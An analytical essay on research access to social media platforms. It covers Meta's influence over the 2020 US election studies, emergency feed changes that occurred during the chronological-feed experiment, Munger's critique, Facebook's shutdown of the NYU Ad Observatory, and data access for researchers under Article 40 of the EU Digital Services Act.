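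Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. The academics agreed, partly because experiments were quicker to analyse and more attractive to leading journals. They could have started with a broad description of how information moved through Facebook, but they didn't publish one until December 2024, long after newspapers had reported that Facebook might not be to blame for polarization.

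Although none of this shows that Meta falsified a result, it counts against Clegg's claim of "full operational and intellectual independence", because the academics could decide how to interpret an experiment only after Meta had agreed to run it. The theory that the field serves digital capitalism predicts this kind of influence, but Meta's researchers may have given the same advice for purely practical reasons.

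### The algorithm changed during the experiment

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's usual algorithm, but the usual algorithm changed during the study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, which were meant to make false claims of voter fraud less visible. Guess and colleagues' article did not mention these changes.

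Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to count how often people saw links to more than a thousand news outlets. From election day until early March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. The emergency changes could explain part of that difference.

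A rough calculation suggests how large that part might be. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the algorithm's share was 59.1. The emergency changes could have affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut the algorithm's share by 24% on those days, its share without them, $x$, satisfies

$$\frac{40x + 51(0.76x)}{91} = 59.1,$$

which gives $x \approx 68$. The gap would then be about 32% instead of 41%. Even if the cut had applied on all 91 days, the gap would still be about 22%.

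On these assumptions, the criticism weakens the finding but does not reverse it. But the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge of false stories after the election could have hidden some of the effect of Meta's changes. The finding on polarization is harder to correct because nobody knows how the ordinary algorithm would have affected people's attitudes in those weeks.

Guess and colleagues wrote that their results might have been different with another ranking system. This is true, but it leaves out that the system in the experiment changed partway through. *Science* published an editorial warning readers about the problem, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

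In 2025 two of the project's academics, Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, said that critics of such collaborations had misrepresented past work. The critics wrote in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. They added that academics who rely on a platform's own classifications make their findings harder to replicate.

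Meta had an obvious reason for the changes other than improving the results, which was to contain false claims about an election. The academics had filed their plans in advance, but preregistration binds only the researchers, so the company could alter half of the comparison without filing anything. The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes began or exactly what they did. Bagchi and colleagues could detect the changes' likely effect only because Meta had shared the second dataset, which it had not updated since 2022.

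### Munger's assessment

The political scientist Kevin Munger admires the craft of the Meta2020 partnership but doubts that it can guide policy. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* (2024), which appeared in the first 2025 issue of *Political Communication*, he argues that the studies produced precise estimates but not much general knowledge about social media.

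Platforms change faster than researchers can repeat a study. The experiment on Instagram's feed took place in 2020. Munger says in the July 2024 blog post *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021 in response to TikTok. The results, published in 2023, therefore described a feed that Instagram no longer used.

Another reason is how the researchers handled uncertain results. In the deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook lowered net votes for Donald Trump by an estimated 0.026 per person (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.046), or 2.6 percentage points of margin among participants. A shift of that size could decide a close state. But the team had tested many outcomes, and after it adjusted for this, the result just missed the threshold the team had set in advance.

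Adjusting for multiple comparisons is good practice, because a researcher who tests 20 outcomes that have not changed can otherwise expect about one false positive at the usual 5% level. But the adjustment also makes real effects harder to detect, and a company can then describe an uncertain result as little or no impact. Repeating the experiment could resolve the uncertainty, but Meta said it had no plans to allow another wave of election research in 2024.

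Munger concludes that governments should not wait for academic studies before regulating platforms, and should make the platforms investigate and disclose their own effects. This would solve the problem of cost, since the $20–25 million Meta reportedly spent on the project was about 0.019% of its 2023 revenue. On its own, it would make the research less independent, because the company would choose the questions and analyse the answers. Outsiders would need enough access to check those answers.

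### Results from 2025 and 2026

The project has continued to publish. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or several other outcomes. For most of the attitudes they measured, Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations, so their finding is more informative than a null result from a small study. They warn that advertising may have larger effects earlier in a campaign or in a less polarized country.

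*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment that cut the content people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70%. The reduction had no measurable effects on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content.

One result is less flattering to Meta. A working paper from April 2025, listed in *US 2020 Election Study* by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that people who left Facebook for six weeks felt slightly better than those who left for one, by 0.060 standard deviations on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041. The release of these small effects is some evidence that Meta kept its promise not to block results, but it is not evidence about experiments that Meta never agreed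 to run.

### Privacy as a reason to refuse

Researchers can sometimes collect data from a company's users instead of from the company. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University did this for the NYU Ad Observatory. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were shown each one. Facebook's public archive of political advertisements left out much of this targeting information.

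Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to the public archive's data. It said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to this, and that a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to protect users' privacy. A senior official at the commission then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

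The company had some reason to worry after Cambridge Analytica, which took the profiles of app users' friends. But the researchers said that the non-users in their data were advertisers, whose names appeared on advertisements they had paid to show. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and consent process before recommending it.

A company that controls access can cite other people's privacy to object to almost any outside study, since nearly everything on a social network involves more than one person. The argument should carry less weight when the company applies it selectively. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Axel Bruns, 2026) describes a keynote in which the information scientist Katrin Weller pointed out that platforms called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling such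 data to customers. A better test is whether an independent reviewer could make the study safe, for instance by removing the names of private individuals.

Access has shrunk in other ways too. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online Harms*, notes that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, the next year. The companies had never been obliged to offer this access, so they did not need to cite privacy to end it.

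Unequal control over knowledge of society is also the subject of Przepiorka's comment on the European Academy of Sociology's standards. Its title borrows the phrase "asymmetric society" from the sociologist James Coleman, who worried that corporations have much more power than the individuals who deal with them. On this view, good conduct by sociologists is not enough. The academy asks them to make their data available for inspection, but a researcher who has only watched Meta's analysis on a shared screen has no raw data to provide. The 2020 project partly overcame this by putting de-identified data in an archive at the University of Michigan, where others can apply to use them.

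### What Article 40 changes

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act turns some access into a legal duty. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. One part requires them to let qualifying researchers use publicly available data. Another, which came into operation in October 2025, covers data that the public cannot see. A request for the second kind goes through these steps:

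1. A researcher at a university or similar body applies to a national regulator. The application must name a *systemic risk*, such as harm to elections or to children, and show why the data are necessary to study it.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides whether to approve the researcher. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. If it approves, the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data.
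4. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator decides.

The European Commission (2025) also requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data. Platforms can suggest how researchers should use sensitive data, for instance only on a secure computer, but their suggestions do not bind the regulator. Unlike in the 2020 partnership, the company cannot choose the researchers or turn down their questions. Researchers still need permission, but from a public body whose decisions they can challenge in court.

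By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller said in September that they had not yet approved any. The Commission has enforced the duty to share public data and has fined X.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how their team applied to study whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had given some candidates an unfair advantage in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the application website opened, and the Irish regulator rejected them almost four months later, on five of seven grounds. They had not proved that they were university researchers, because they had sent documents in a language that was not official in Ireland.

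Goanta and Iamnitchi still support Article 40 and largely blame themselves, because they treated the application like one for a research grant when it was a legal procedure that needed a university's lawyers and security officers. This is a fair lesson, but it suggests that rich universities will find the process easier. A small team that wants to avoid depending on Meta might not be able to afford to apply.

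Researchers also have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold, but Weller finds these superficial so far. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) notes that the law never defines "data" and that platforms interpret the word narrowly, as predefined sets of anonymous numbers. A researcher who wants to read moderators' instructions might therefore have to argue that a document counts as data.

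Article 40 also does not give anyone the right to change a feed, so academics could not use it to repeat the 2020 experiments without the company's help. They might be able to request the results of experiments that a platform had run for its own purposes, which would make it much harder for a company to withhold unwelcome ones. Researchers asked for this access when the EU was drafting the rules.

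### How to tell whether permission matters

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers studied the same question with different kinds of access.

| Access | Example | Who can stop the study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | The 2020 election experiments | The company | The company can refuse questions |
| Legally required | Article 40 | A regulator or court | Slow, and no power to run experiments |
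| Independent | The NYU browser extension | The company, if it can block the tool | Smaller, self-selected samples and less data |

Some comparisons already exist. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew and Rumor Exposure* (2025) describes research by Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos, who used web-browsing data from the 2020 election. They found that Facebook as a whole increased the reach of low-quality publishers, but changes to its algorithm reduced visits to them. These findings fit Bagchi and colleagues' account better than Clegg's.

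Independent access can also produce findings that favor a platform. In another study described there, Duskin and colleagues found that following Twitter's friend recommendations produced networks that were less politically uniform and less likely to share false election stories than networks built on other users' endorsements.

These studies asked different questions, so any difference in their results could come from the questions rather than from the kind of access researchers had. A fair comparison would fix the platform, the period and the measure of harm in advance, and publish every result. If independent studies then found much larger effects than permitted ones, companies' control would be a likely cause, though researchers would still have to rule out differences in who volunteered. If the results agreed, that would be a good reason to trust permitted studies on that question.

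Even perfect agreement would not show that companies allow the right questions. To let readers check this, every partnership could publish the proposals the company refused and its reasons. Suppose academics propose 40 experiments and the company allows 20. A regulator could later obtain the company's internal results on the other 20, where they exist. If 2 of the 20 permitted experiments showed harm, and internal results showed harm for 10 of the 20 refused ones, the permitted studies could all be accurate and still give a misleading picture of the platform.

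A public log of major changes to algorithms would help researchers, whatever kind of access they have to the data. With one, Guess and colleagues could have analysed the weeks before and after the emergency measures separately, and Bagchi and colleagues would not have had to infer the changes from a drop in a graph. Companies could delay entries that might help spammers.

A suitable test may come soon from Meta, which agreed in August 2026, subject to a court's approval, to set default time limits for American teenagers and restrict their use at night. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. Meta could let academics analyse its records of teenagers' use, and another team could ask families to share records from their phones. If Britain gets similar protections, as its government expects, it could also require Meta to give approved researchers the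 data. The phone records would be especially useful for checking whether teenagers slept more or just moved to another app, because Meta's data would not show what they did after leaving its apps.
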